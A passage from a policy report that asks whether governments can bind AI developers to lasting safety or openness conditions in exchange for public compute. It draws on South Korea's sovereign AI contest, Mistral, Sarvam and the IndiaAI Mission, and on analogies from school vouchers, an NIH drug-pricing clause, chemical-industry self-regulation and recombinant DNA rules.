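These rules probably favor large companies. A company with millions of customers knows more about what ordinary users like than a small research team, and it has more staff to polish a product. The ministry can reasonably want a model that people will use, but the scoring gives large companies another reason to enter and small ones a reason to doubt their chances.

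Safety was not a separate category in this scoring, though the experts may have considered it. Conditions that last only as long as the support does stop applying to a developer once it is eliminated. Each round eliminates a developer, and the one eliminated in August 2026 had the model that scored highest on the index.

### Official status as a reason to accept

The Korean press calls the contestants "national representative AI", the term it would use for an Olympic team. That title may be worth more than several million dollars of computing to a company that sells AI to cautious banks or ministries. The stigma of losing official approval is indirect evidence that people value it.

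Status can also lead to contracts. Ryu said at the August briefing that he expected industry and public services to use the project's models, and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has described wider use in both as a goal. So far, this is more an expectation than a guaranteed order. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, quotes Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, who was still urging the government in December 2026 to become the first customer of domestic AI companies. He pointed out that good companies struggle to find buyers without a sales record.

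A less flattering explanation is that telecoms companies and conglomerates depend on the Korean government for licences and regulation, and may find it hard to ignore a national project. Another is that the conditions did not require them to give up much. SK Telecom earns its money mainly from phone and internet subscriptions and Naver from search advertising and shopping, so either can publish a model without giving away its main product.

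Nobody has measured how much each of these reasons mattered. SK Telecom is the best evidence that chips were not the only reason to join, because it entered as a supplier of computing and stayed when it became a recipient. Upstage's motives are harder to infer, since a startup would want both the chips and the title.

All of these companies are well funded by Korean standards but some way from the world frontier. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that Bae's stated aim for the third stage is to bring the models closer to the open-weight models that people use globally. Nam reports doubts in the market about whether they can compete with the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. American frontier developers are absent because the contest was for domestic technology, so they could not have led a team. They would also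 have had less use for the prize, since an official Korean title matters much more to a company whose customers are mostly Korean than to one that already sells everywhere.

Prestige therefore widens the range of companies that will accept conditions, at least in their home country. It can attract a developer that has its own chips, whereas a small grant of GPU hours usually can't. To attract a frontier developer the same way, a government would need to offer a title or contract that carried value in the developer's own market, and the American government is better placed to do that than the Korean government.

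### A larger offer with state shareholding

After Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026, the Korean ministry started to doubt that its project was big enough. Ryu told reporters in October that officials had consulted companies and experts until mid-June. A transcript of his answers, *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"* (이, 2026), records a shared view that competition had moved to a different level. Companies already in the contest told the ministry that distributing a few more GPUs would not close the gap and Korea would have to pool its resources.

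The ministry is therefore adding a separate frontier AI project with 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion. According to Nam's October report, 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and the remaining 800 billion would buy training data. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026) reports that Ryu still called it unrealistic to try to match the American companies and hopes instead to come close to the best Chinese open models.

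The terms are more demanding than before. The state would buy equity instead of giving a grant, so that the public shares in any profits. Private investors would have to match the state's money, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank would review the investment. Bae told parliament that the ministry first considered giving the work to the two finalists of the existing contest (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). It switched to an open call and equity because providing 10,000 chips, when each company now gets about 1,000, would look like favouritism.

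Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member of parliament, put the private share at 11 trillion won and asked whether companies would feel pressure to contribute. If they do, investment by many companies would be poor evidence that the terms were attractive.

Companies also don't know what they would be joining, because the ministry hasn't decided whether to set up a new company for the project, which firms would lead it, or whether to admit foreign investors. 유 (2026), in the reporter's column *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, complains that businesses still can't tell what they would gain. They also have some reason to be cautious because the ministry has changed the existing contest's criteria between rounds. Ryu defends this as aiming at a "moving target", and for the third round he wants the companies to confirm in writing that they understand the rules.

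The old contest continues alongside the new project. Its third stage runs until the end of January 2027, and the ministry expects to name two finalists in mid-February. Each finalist is due to get 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027 but may instead choose to take part in the frontier project, possibly with some advantage in the selection.

Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026, with 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent to build a top-tier Korean model. The ministry had planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and to choose the companies as early as February (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). On that timetable, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage would have to decide whether to sell the state a stake before they knew which of them had won the first contest.

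## Mistral and Sarvam, which used public compute before they grew

Public compute mostly goes to small developers, but these can grow. If a condition still applied after a company grew, a government could bind a future frontier developer while the company was short of chips and had good reason to accept. Mistral, in France, and Sarvam, in India, both used public compute early and then raised hundreds of millions of dollars from private investors, so what they did next might show whether conditions last as a company grows.

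### Mistral's summer on Leonardo

Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in February 2023. That summer the company ran experiments on Leonardo, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Bologna. EU officials later called this an early pilot of their plan to open EuroHPC supercomputers to AI startups, according to TechCrunch's December 2023 article *EU to expand support for AI startups to tap its supercomputers*.

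Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told TechCrunch that these were a few small experiments and that Mistral had trained all its models on its own cluster. *Mistral 7B* (2023), Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues' paper on the company's first model, thanks the American cloud company CoreWeave for help with the cluster and the operators of Leonardo "for their resources and help". Neither Mensch nor the paper gave the number of GPU hours. Leonardo may have saved the company some time, but Mistral would very probably exist without it.

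The terms of the pilot do not appear to be public, though the rules for similar access suggest they were light. Cineca's *Acknowledgements in publications* tells users of Leonardo to credit the computing centre and the award in every paper, and *Mistral 7B* did roughly that. Companies paid nothing to use LUMI if they published their results openly or worked with academics, according to Science|Business' *Commission proposes ‘artificial intelligence factories’*. If Leonardo had the same rule, Mistral's paper would probably have satisfied it.

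The European Commission started talking about responsibility that November, when it promised access for "ethical and responsible AI start-ups" in *Commission opens access to EU supercomputers to speed up artificial intelligence development*. By then Mistral had finished its experiments and released its first model.

Mistral also had little need to accept burdensome conditions. It had raised almost €500 million by December 2023, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023). About €385 million of that came from the December round and roughly €100 million from earlier investors. A government that wanted to trade compute for lasting conditions would have had only a few months to do so, and even then Mistral could already pay for a cluster.

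### From user to supplier

In early 2025 Mistral announced plans to build its first AI cluster in France, in Essonne, south of Paris, at a reported cost of a billion euros (Capacity Media, *Europe's OpenAI rival Mistral to build billion-euro data centre in Paris*). That March, the private companies Fluidstack and Eclairion said they would build Mistral a supercomputer there in phases (AIwire, *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deploy High-Density AI Supercomputer in France*, 2025).

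Mistral then began supplying computing to others. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* describes a service for governments, companies and research institutions that uses 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If Mistral used all of them itself, it would get the estimated 10 million GPU hours of the EU's 2026 contest in a little over three weeks.

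Mistral's later releases do not suggest that public compute left it with a lasting commitment to openness. The company published the weights of its first model under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. In February 2024 it launched a more capable model, Mistral Large, which customers could reach only through an online service. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. The company has offered both open and commercial models for most of its life. Its choices look like business strategy, since an old obligation to EuroHPC would not explain why it closed one flagship model and opened a later one.

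Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, has about a trillion parameters. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that it scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind open models from four Chinese companies, and calls it the best model from outside the United States and China. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 47 that Korea's Motif scored on the index in August, unless Artificial Analysis changed the scale in between. Either way, Mistral has become a large company by European standards without reaching the frontier. Its duties now come mainly from the AI Act, which would apply even if it had never used Leonardo.

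### India's discount and what the state gets for it

The IndiaAI Mission is a government programme worth 103.7 billion rupees (more than $1 billion) that aims to build up Indian AI and reduce reliance on foreign technology. It subsidises the use of chips owned by private providers, giving selected users up to 40% off the hourly price. This is less generous per hour than a full British or European grant, under which a startup pays nothing.

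ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports the main figures a minister gave parliament in August 2026. The government had approved 237 projects for 9.3 million subsidised GPU hours from 15 approved providers, an average of about 39,000 hours per project. At a price of $2 an hour, the discount on an average award would be worth about $31,000.

The government had also chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models: 12 for large multimodal models (which handle more than text) and eight for small language models. Applicants keep the intellectual property. In his reply, the minister listed finished models from Sarvam, the speech company Gnani.AI, the video company Avataar AI and BharatGen, which builds multilingual models. He did not mention any duty to publish a model's weights or any safety test.

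Sarvam, based in Bangalore, was one of the first startups to get the subsidy. Its co-founder Pratyush Kumar says it used the chips to train a 105-billion-parameter model from scratch. It has also released a 30-billion-parameter model, and the Mission is now supporting its work on a trillion-parameter model. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) groups Sarvam's models with "other open-weight models", so the company seems to have published their weights, with no obvious obligation to do so.

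The least common term is a claim on the company's shares. In return for cheap computing, Sarvam issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are loans that must later turn into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* (2026), citing The Economic Times, reports that officials expected the debentures to become a 1–2% stake during a $300 million funding round. An official said the state had to capture some value from its support even though it had not made an ordinary investment.

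At the round's valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15–30 million. If a 40% discount were worth the same amount, the computing would have had a list price of $37.5–75 million, enough to buy 19–38 million GPU hours at $2 each. But the minister's total for all 237 projects was 9.3 million GPU hours. Either that total leaves out the largest model builders, or the shares the state gets through the debentures are worth more than the discount it provided.

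It is unclear whether the debentures have converted. Sarvam raised $234 million in June 2026, mostly from the Indian technology company HCLTech, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that a $75 million extension closed in August. The two amounts add up to slightly more than the planned $300 million, so the debentures should have converted by now if the government kept to its plan.

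Sarvam's acceptance does show that an ambitious startup will give up some equity for compute, which Britain's Sovereign AI fund does not ask for.

### Chinese models on private chips

In November 2026, Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service through which businesses pay to use AI models that run in India. Its catalogue includes Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma, and models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Many people objected online that a company the state had supported to make India independent was now selling Chinese AI. *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (Rai, 2026) reports that Sarvam was by then processing over 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model. Kumar put India's total use at a few trillion tokens a day.

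The company defended itself by saying it had bought the chips for Token Factory with its investors' money. The source of the money mattered because India oversees recipients of its subsidy to stop them reselling chip time, and a business that charges by the token is in effect selling chip time. The founders also argued that the service keeps Indian users' data in India and brings in revenue to pay for model development.

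The government agreed. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the electronics and IT ministry, said he saw no misuse, because the Mission supported Sarvam's work on its own models and the company had delivered them (Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026)). He added that AI companies need income and that government departments use open-weight models too. But he relied partly on "what Sarvam has told us", which is weaker evidence than an audit of what the chips were used for.

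Even with a perfect audit, a 40% discount on training would leave Sarvam with more of its own cash to spend on chips for Token Factory. The ministry could only have prevented this by attaching its condition to the whole company, for example by forbidding Sarvam to sell Chinese models for five years. Sarvam might have refused that condition, because it would have lost a whole line of business.

South Korea's ministry had expelled Naver Cloud because the model it entered in the contest contained a single Alibaba component. Sarvam, however, says it built its subsidised model from scratch and used the Chinese models only in a separate business.

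The Indian critics Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that the dispute over Sarvam's conduct missed the larger problem, which is that India has backed a few chosen companies without building the wider industry around them. They accept that a company with public support must answer for the capabilities it was expected to develop, but they blame government policy for shaping its commercial choices.

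### What could outlast a grant

An open licence is the most durable of the possible ties a state could require. Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so Mistral can't take its first model back from people who follow the licence, however large the company becomes. But the licence covers only that model, and Mistral can keep the next one closed. The first model also stays available with its weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues found that Mistral 7B declined all 175 unsafe requests in a test when they added recommended instructions, but anyone who runs the model can leave those instructions out.

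A shareholding lasts until the state sells it, and it is the only tie in the two cases that covers the whole company. But the government expected a stake of only 1–2% in Sarvam, and under Indian company law shareholders need more than a quarter of the votes cast to block a major resolution. If Sarvam sold new shares worth 20% of the company in each of three funding rounds, a 1.5% stake would shrink to 0.77%. If the company's value had meanwhile risen tenfold, the stake would be worth about $115 million, up from $22.5 million, but would carry about half the voting power. With more money at risk, the state might be slower to impose safety rules that lowered the share price.

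The EU has a similar but weaker tie to Mistral. The European Investment Fund (EIF), an EU body that backs young companies mostly through private venture funds, supported Mistral's seed financing. An investor in such a fund normally shares in the profits but does not vote on how the company runs.

The state could write a contract that goes much further, requiring a recipient to accept outside safety tests on every model it ever trains above some threshold. This duty would not burden the company until it grew. No published account of Mistral or Sarvam describes such a term.

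It would also bring back adverse selection in a new form. Suppose, using invented figures, that the grant is a million GPU hours, worth $2 million, and that the tests would eventually cost a frontier developer $100 million. A founder who sees a 1% chance of reaching the frontier expects the term to cost $1 million, and accepts. One who sees a 5% chance expects it to cost $5 million, and declines. If founders' estimates are roughly accurate, the term drives away the startups most likely to reach the frontier, which are the ones it is meant to cover. The effect could be smaller if startups desperate for chips care little about costs ten years away, but their investors would probably consider those costs.

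Enforcement also gets harder. While a company still needs public chips, the state can cut off its access. Once the company has its own chips, the state needs some other penalty. If the contract only let the government reclaim the $2 million, a large company could repay it and ignore the conditions. India can still put pressure on Sarvam because it is supporting the company's trillion-parameter model. Europe had no such leverage over Mistral, which stopped needing Leonardo within months.

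Conditions could plausibly outlast the funding through habit, but there is little evidence of that here. A startup that sets up safety testing to satisfy a funder might keep it, because the staff and software are already in place. Mistral and Sarvam can't show whether this happens, since neither is known to have been required to do any safety testing. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes how Sarvam still trains its own models from scratch. That is also its selling point and what the state is still paying for, so habit may not be the reason.

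People who change jobs could also carry practices with them. Mistral's founders came to their startup from large private laboratories, and an investor quoted by the EIF thought they were among perhaps 150 people in the world with hands-on experience of language models at that scale. For a safety condition to spread through job changes, people would need to carry habits the other way, from a publicly supported startup to a frontier developer. Nothing known about Mistral or Sarvam shows this happening.

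### How today's American leaders started

None of the leading American developers is known to have depended on public compute when it was small. Google and Meta were already among the world's largest companies when they began training large language models. OpenAI started in 2015 with donations from wealthy individuals and companies, including Amazon's cloud business, and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Anthropic raised $124 million within months of its founding in 2021. Many of their researchers had studied at publicly funded universities, but that gave the state no say in how the companies later behaved.

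American AI companies had private alternatives to public compute that European and Indian companies mostly lacked. In 2024, The Economist's *Europe wants startups to do AI with supercomputers* reported that America had many clusters of more than 20,000 top-end AI chips, while a facility with 1,000 was big for Europe. Bettina Stark-Watzinger, then Germany's research minister, told Science|Business that no state or group of states could match what companies like Microsoft and Google were investing.

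Public compute therefore appeals most to young companies in places that have not yet produced a frontier developer. Sarvam is a success by Indian standards, but Business Standard put Anthropic's value at its November 2026 stock market debut at $1.8 trillion, about 1,200 times Sarvam's. If a government had attached permanent safety terms to all the compute it gave startups in 2015, those terms would probably bind none of the companies whose models now matter most.

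The next frontier developer could start differently, and a programme that supports many startups is more likely to include it. If 100 recipients each had an independent 1-in-500 chance of reaching the frontier, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. The 1-in-500 figure is a guess and may well be too high. The founders most confident of success would also be the most likely to turn down a permanent condition, or to find investors who would fund them without public compute.

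## Who refuses conditions in other publicly supported schemes

The prediction that the most promising founders would refuse a lasting condition is untested, because no government has offered similar developers the same public compute on different terms to see who drops out. The closest evidence comes from studies of American private schools deciding whether to take publicly funded pupils, drug companies deciding whether to work with government laboratories, and chemical manufacturers under a code that their trade association wrote.

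### Private schools and vouchers

A school voucher is public money that a family can spend at a private school. Schools choose whether to accept vouchers, and states often set rules for those that do. A half-empty school has more reason to accept the rules than a popular one, which can fill its places without vouchers. Similarly, an AI developer with its own chips can do without a grant of public compute.

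For *The Effects of Regulations on Private School Choice Program Participation* (2018), DeAngelis, Burke and Wolf emailed almost 3,000 private-school leaders in Florida and asked whether their schools would join an imaginary new voucher programme worth $6,000 per pupil a year. They told one randomly chosen group that the programme came with no new rules, and told each of the other groups about a single rule. Two later papers of the same title repeated the experiment, one in California and New York (DeAngelis, Burke and Wolf, 2019) and the other with a national sample (DeAngelis, Burke and colleagues, 2023).

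The table shows by how many percentage points each rule reduced the share of leaders who were "certain to participate", after adjusting for differences between the schools. An asterisk marks a result that chance would produce less than one time in 20 if the rule had no effect.

| Rule | Florida | California and New York | National sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit all applicants, by lottery if there are too many | −17.4* | −19.7* | −13.9 |
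| Give every pupil the state's tests | −11.6* | −9.0 | −8.0 |
| Give every pupil a national test | Not asked | −2.5 | −11.5 |
| Accept $6,000 as full payment | −3.8 | −0.4 | −16.0 |
| Replies | 327 | 356 | 164 |

In the first two experiments, about a third of the leaders who were shown no new rules were certain to join, so the admissions rule cut that share by more than half. The true effect in Florida may be larger. Only 52% of the leaders who started the survey with the admissions rule finished it, compared with 71% of those who were shown no rule. The researchers suspect that some leaders did not want to put on record that they would turn pupils away.

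In California and New York, requiring a national test seemed to deter few schools from participating. DeAngelis and colleagues attribute this to schools being able to choose which test to use, and to many already using one. If choice does make a condition more acceptable, a state might deter fewer AI developers by letting them choose among approved safety testers. But in the national sample, the estimated deterrent effect was larger for national tests than for state tests, and neither was clearly different from zero. The idea is still plausible, but these experiments don't establish it.

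The evidence has other weaknesses. The school leaders were asked about an imaginary programme, so their answers didn't commit their schools to anything. Only 11% of the leaders replied in Florida, 8% in California and New York, and under 2% in the national sample, even after the researchers offered gift cards worth up to $100. Two of the main researchers worked at the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation, think tanks that favour school choice and light regulation. Random assignment limits how far their views could have shaped the results, but they chose which rules to test and how to word them.

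### Whether the better schools stayed out

A rule that deters schools in general does not necessarily deter the best ones. None of the surveys measured quality directly, so the researchers used tuition as a rough guide. In Florida, each extra $1,000 of tuition increased the deterrent effect of state tests by about 1.4 points and that of the payment rule by about 1.3 points. The payment rule result is partly arithmetic, since a school that charges $20,000 would give up $14,000 per voucher pupil, while one that charges $7,000 would give up $1,000.

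The researchers found no such pattern in California and New York. In the national sample, expensive schools were again more sensitive to the admissions and state-testing rules. But DeAngelis and colleagues also found that all four rules were more off-putting to schools that reported more fights, bullying and similar problems, which is hard to explain if rules mainly repelled good schools.

Louisiana's voucher programme, which expanded statewide in 2012, provides evidence from real decisions. Its rules resembled those in the experiments. Schools had to accept the voucher as full payment, give voucher pupils the state's tests, and use a lottery to choose among applicants with equal priority. *Free to Choose* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Walters, 2017) compares the roughly one-third of private schools that took part with the rest. Participating schools charged an average of $4,898 a year, compared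 with $5,760 at the others. Between 2000 and 2012, enrolment fell by about 12% at the participating schools and grew by about 3% at the others.

The lotteries also let researchers measure the schools' effect on learning, because chance decided which of two similar applicants got a place. Using data on 1,412 applicants, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found that a year at a participating school lowered maths scores by 0.41 standard deviations. The share of pupils who passed fell from 57% to 35%. A cautious correction for missing scores still left a loss of about 0.18 standard deviations.

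The losses were largest at the schools with the lowest tuition. Each extra $1,000 of tuition was associated with maths results 0.26 standard deviations higher, which implies that a school charging $5,760, the average among non-participants, would have done almost no harm. The schools that were shrinking fastest did not have worse results, although the paper on California and New York cites the Louisiana study as if they did.

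The better schools therefore probably did stay out in Louisiana, if price is a fair guide to quality beyond the schools in the study. It is less certain that the rules kept them out. A voucher covered a school's full tuition up to what the local public schools spent per pupil, an average of $8,605. A school charging $5,760 would usually have lost nothing by accepting the voucher as full payment, so that rule can only have deterred the minority of schools that charged more than the voucher covered. Milwaukee's programme raised maths scores in an earlier study, even though it also banned extra fees at the time.

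In an earlier survey that the voucher experimenters cite, 74% of leaders at non-participating Louisiana schools gave pupils' academic preparation as a main reason for staying out, and 64% gave future regulation that might come with participation. A school that fears later rules may stay out even if it could accept the current ones.

Among the schools that accepted its voucher conditions, Louisiana barred 23 with low scores from taking new voucher pupils, but the others did pupils just as much harm. Raw scores depend heavily on which pupils a school enrols, so they were a poor measure of what it taught them. A safety test attached to public compute could fail in the same way if models could score well on it for reasons other than being safe.

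Schools deciding whether to accept vouchers are more like startups or mid-sized developers than frontier developers. A few dozen vouchers can keep a struggling school open, and many financially secure schools would find them useful too. If schools refuse money they could use rather than accept a rule on admissions, frontier developers will probably refuse compute they hardly need over a much less demanding condition.

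### Drug companies and the price of medicines

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, has offered companies support that is more like public compute. A 1986 law lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research agreements with companies. The laboratory can contribute staff, services and property but not money. In return for its own contribution, the company can negotiate a licence for inventions that government scientists make during the project.

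In 1987 AZT, the first drug found to slow the virus that causes AIDS, went on sale at $8,000 to $10,000 per patient a year. Government scientists had helped develop it, and the price angered members of Congress and the public. Two years later, NIH's parent agency added a "reasonable pricing" clause to its standard agreements. The clause called for a reasonable relationship between a product's price, the public investment in it and the public's health needs.

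The condition looked mild because it mattered only if a company took an exclusive licence, and even then the company might only have to justify its price in confidence. Under the standard licence, the government could not set prices and the company could make a reasonable profit.

Even so, about ten companies were unwilling to sign agreements with the clause, according to NIH's report on two panels that reviewed the policy (NIH, 1994). The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that Merck had apparently told NIH it would not take part, which would be a refusal in the strict sense. It also relayed an NIH researcher's account that officials were removing the clause from an agreement with Pfizer to secure the company's participation. No public compute programme outside South Korea has produced equally direct evidence of refusal.

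According to NIH, companies objected mainly to the uncertainty. They could not tell when or how the government might intervene in a pricing decision, because the clause defined neither a reasonable price nor a procedure for judging one. NIH dropped the clause in April 1995. In the notice announcing the change, NIH director Harold Varmus said that it had driven industry away "without providing an offsetting benefit to the public". By then, no company had sold a product that it had developed under one of these agreements and licensed exclusively, so the price review had not yet been applied to any such product.

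### What happened when NIH dropped the clause

*The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH* (Love, 2021) gives the annual figures for these agreements. The table shows averages calculated from those figures.

| Period | Standard agreements per year | Materials agreements per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–88, before the clause | 11 | None |
| 1989, when the clause began | 42 | None |
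| 1990–95, with the clause | 32 | None |
| 1996–2000, after the clause | 40 | 85 |

Opponents of price conditions count standard and materials agreements together. By their count, the number fell from 42 in 1989 to about 32 a year under the clause, then rose to 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997. Love, writing for Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, objects that materials agreements did not exist before 1996. He considers them essentially a new name for contracts that NIH had already used to exchange research materials. In 1997 NIH signed 32 standard agreements, about the yearly average under the clause.

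Love is right that the combined totals can't be compared. Standard agreements alone rose by about a quarter while NIH's budget was also growing. Per billion dollars of budget, the number fell from about 3.3 to 2.8. The budget is an imperfect yardstick, because NIH spends most of it on outside researchers rather than in the laboratories that sign these agreements. The number of agreements also fell to 22 in 2006 and 23 in 2007, long after the clause was removed, so it clearly depends on many other things.

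The period before the clause is a poor baseline because the agreements were new and their number was growing from almost nothing. In 1994, with the clause in force, the NIH panels found no decline in the total number of agreements.

But Love may understate the clause's effect on the sharing of research materials. NIH scientists had complained that wary companies would not share materials even outside a formal agreement, so removing the clause could have helped the new type of agreement grow. NIH made both changes within about a year, which makes it impossible to separate their effects.

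The larger problem is that both sides are arguing about the number of companies. If Merck had withdrawn and a small biotechnology firm had taken its place, the total would not have changed. Ten companies were a tiny share of an industry with some 1,300 small biotechnology firms, but they could have had a large share of its ability to test and sell a new drug. The 1994 panels are weak evidence that they did. Several companies on the first panel had said they would no longer sign, and its members included employees of Pfizer, Bristol Myers Squibb, Upjohn and Eli Lilly.

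Overall, the evidence suggests that the clause drove away some important partners but did not greatly reduce the number of agreements. Companies had reason to exaggerate their objections, because threatening to leave helped get the clause removed. But NIH's own scientists, who had less reason to defend high drug prices, also reported lost collaborations.

For public compute, the closest equivalent would be a grant that let a ministry later review the price or release of the resulting model. A company whose income depends on that model might well react as Merck did. The bargaining position would be different, though, because NIH sometimes needed the one company that owned the drug its scientists wanted to study, whereas a state can lend its chips to someone else. A refusal therefore need not stop any research, but it still leaves the refusing company's models outside the conditions.

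### A code that kept the dirtier companies

Chemical manufacturers behaved differently under a private scheme whose main reward was a better reputation. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later, the main US chemical trade association created a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Nash, who studied such codes, notes that they have appeared in industries the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves.

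*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the code could enforce. It listed over 100 management practices, such as planning for emergencies and reducing waste, but set no limit on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress, and nobody had to check the grades. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

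A company with a poor record can benefit from such a code if outsiders can't see how members behave, because membership makes the company look careful. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". They also considered whether members might improve without penalties, by embarrassing one another at meetings and sharing good methods. Using official data on toxic emissions, they found that members were dirtier than comparable companies outside the association and did not improve faster.

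It is safer to conclude that the code required too little to drive the dirtier members out than that it attracted polluters. The association dates from 1872 and also lobbies for its members, so many companies must have joined long before Responsible Care existed and for other reasons. Very large companies also had a reason to take part, whatever their own record. A company like DuPont makes up so much of the industry that it benefits from a better public image even if smaller members contribute nothing.

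Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes in 2003 and found that cleaner companies tended to join where an association could credibly threaten to expel members that broke the rules, while dirtier ones tended to join where there was no such threat. This fits the theory, because membership is worth more to a careful company if careless ones can't keep it. But a comparison of four programmes in different industries cannot show that sanctions alone made the difference.

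By 2002 the chemical association had replaced its old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the industry's reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective codes depend on pressure from campaigners or regulators, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

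A public compute programme could create the same smoke screen if it gave recipients an official mark of responsibility and let them assess their own safety. South Korea's contest shows that companies with their own chips will compete for a government title. If the title were for safety, the developer with the most worrying record might gain the most from it. The programme would count that developer as covered, even though its models would be no safer.

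Outside checks and a real threat of expulsion would solve that problem, but the developers most likely to fail the checks would stay away. Strict conditions may therefore change only companies that were already fairly careful, and lenient ones may attract the riskiest companies without changing them.

A government has some advantages over a trade association in enforcing conditions. Competition law restricts how far rival companies can punish one another, whereas a ministry can inspect its own machines and switch off a recipient's access. But a frontier developer that joined for the title would lose nothing else if it were removed.

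### Which conditions drive applicants away

The admissions rule and the pricing clause both affected decisions central to the organisation, such as whom a school teaches or what a company charges. Rules about testing had a smaller and less consistent effect. Conditions on compute that control a model's release or price would probably cause more refusals than a duty to test it. These would include an open-weights requirement for a company that sells access to its model.

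Uncertainty also seems to deter organisations, even when the immediate burden is light. Private schools feared rules that did not yet exist, and drug companies feared a price review they could not predict. A ministry could reduce this fear by stating which tests it will run, what counts as failure and when the duty ends. But AI changes quickly, and a contract that fixes the tests may leave out a danger nobody foresaw when the parties signed it.

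Organisations should also accept a condition more readily if it covers less of what they do, but none of the experiments tested this. School leaders in the experiments responded to a requirement to test every pupil, whereas Louisiana required tests only for pupils with vouchers. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how much a programme like Louisiana's would deter schools. Likewise, a developer should find it much easier to accept tests of the model it trained on public machines than tests of every model it makes.

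The NIH panels discussed two compromises that would transfer fairly well to public AI compute. One was to replace the pricing clause with an "accessibility plan", in which the company would set out how patients would get the drug. A developer could similarly write its own safety plan and agree to follow it. This would remove much of the uncertainty, but without outside checks the plan would have the same weakness as Responsible Care.

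The other was to keep the clause only for drugs with no effective substitute. A compute programme could likewise reserve its strictest terms for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Most applicants would never reach that threshold, so the terms would have little effect on them. Founders who expected to reach it would still have a reason to refuse.

Governments could test these guesses cheaply. Britain's Sovereign AI fund could randomly assign each of its next 200 applicants one of four sets of terms and ask whether they would accept a grant under them. Each group would have 50 applicants, compared with 62 to 92 replies per group in the Florida experiment, so the survey would detect only large effects. Applicants might also say what they thought the fund wanted to hear, unless someone independent ran the survey and kept the answers from the people awarding the grants. There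 are too few frontier developers for such an experiment, so a government would have to make them a serious offer, publish the terms and record who declined.

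## The recombinant DNA rules, which bound funded laboratories and were followed by companies

NIH attached safety rules to its research grants thirteen years before the pricing clause that drove some drug companies away. Most private companies apparently followed the rules, though they didn't have to. This is the strongest known case of conditions on public money affecting people who received none of it.

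The rules covered recombinant DNA, a technique for moving genes from the cells of one species into those of another. Biologists first reported it in 1972, and some soon worried that a harmless bacterium might pick up a gene that made it infectious. The NIH official Talbot recounted in a 1983 history, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, that the people who used the technique raised the alarm themselves. In 1974 a group of leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments and asked NIH to write guidelines. In February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, in California, and recommended going ahead with most of the work under suitable precautions.

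NIH issued its Guidelines in June 1976. They governed its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. NIH said in its press release that it also expected other laboratories, in the United States and abroad, to adopt them (NIH, 1976).

### How the rules worked

The Guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and assigned most others a level of physical containment, the equipment and procedures that keep organisms inside the laboratory.

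| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Good laboratory practice, trained staff and decontaminated waste, as in a hospital laboratory |
| P2 | Warning signs, no public access, and safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inward, so that organisms do not drift out |
| P4 | Airlocks, decontaminated air, a shower room, and sealed cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves |

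Riskier experiments also needed biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that would probably die if they escaped. For example, scientists altered a common laboratory strain so that it depended on nutrients that are scarce in nature.

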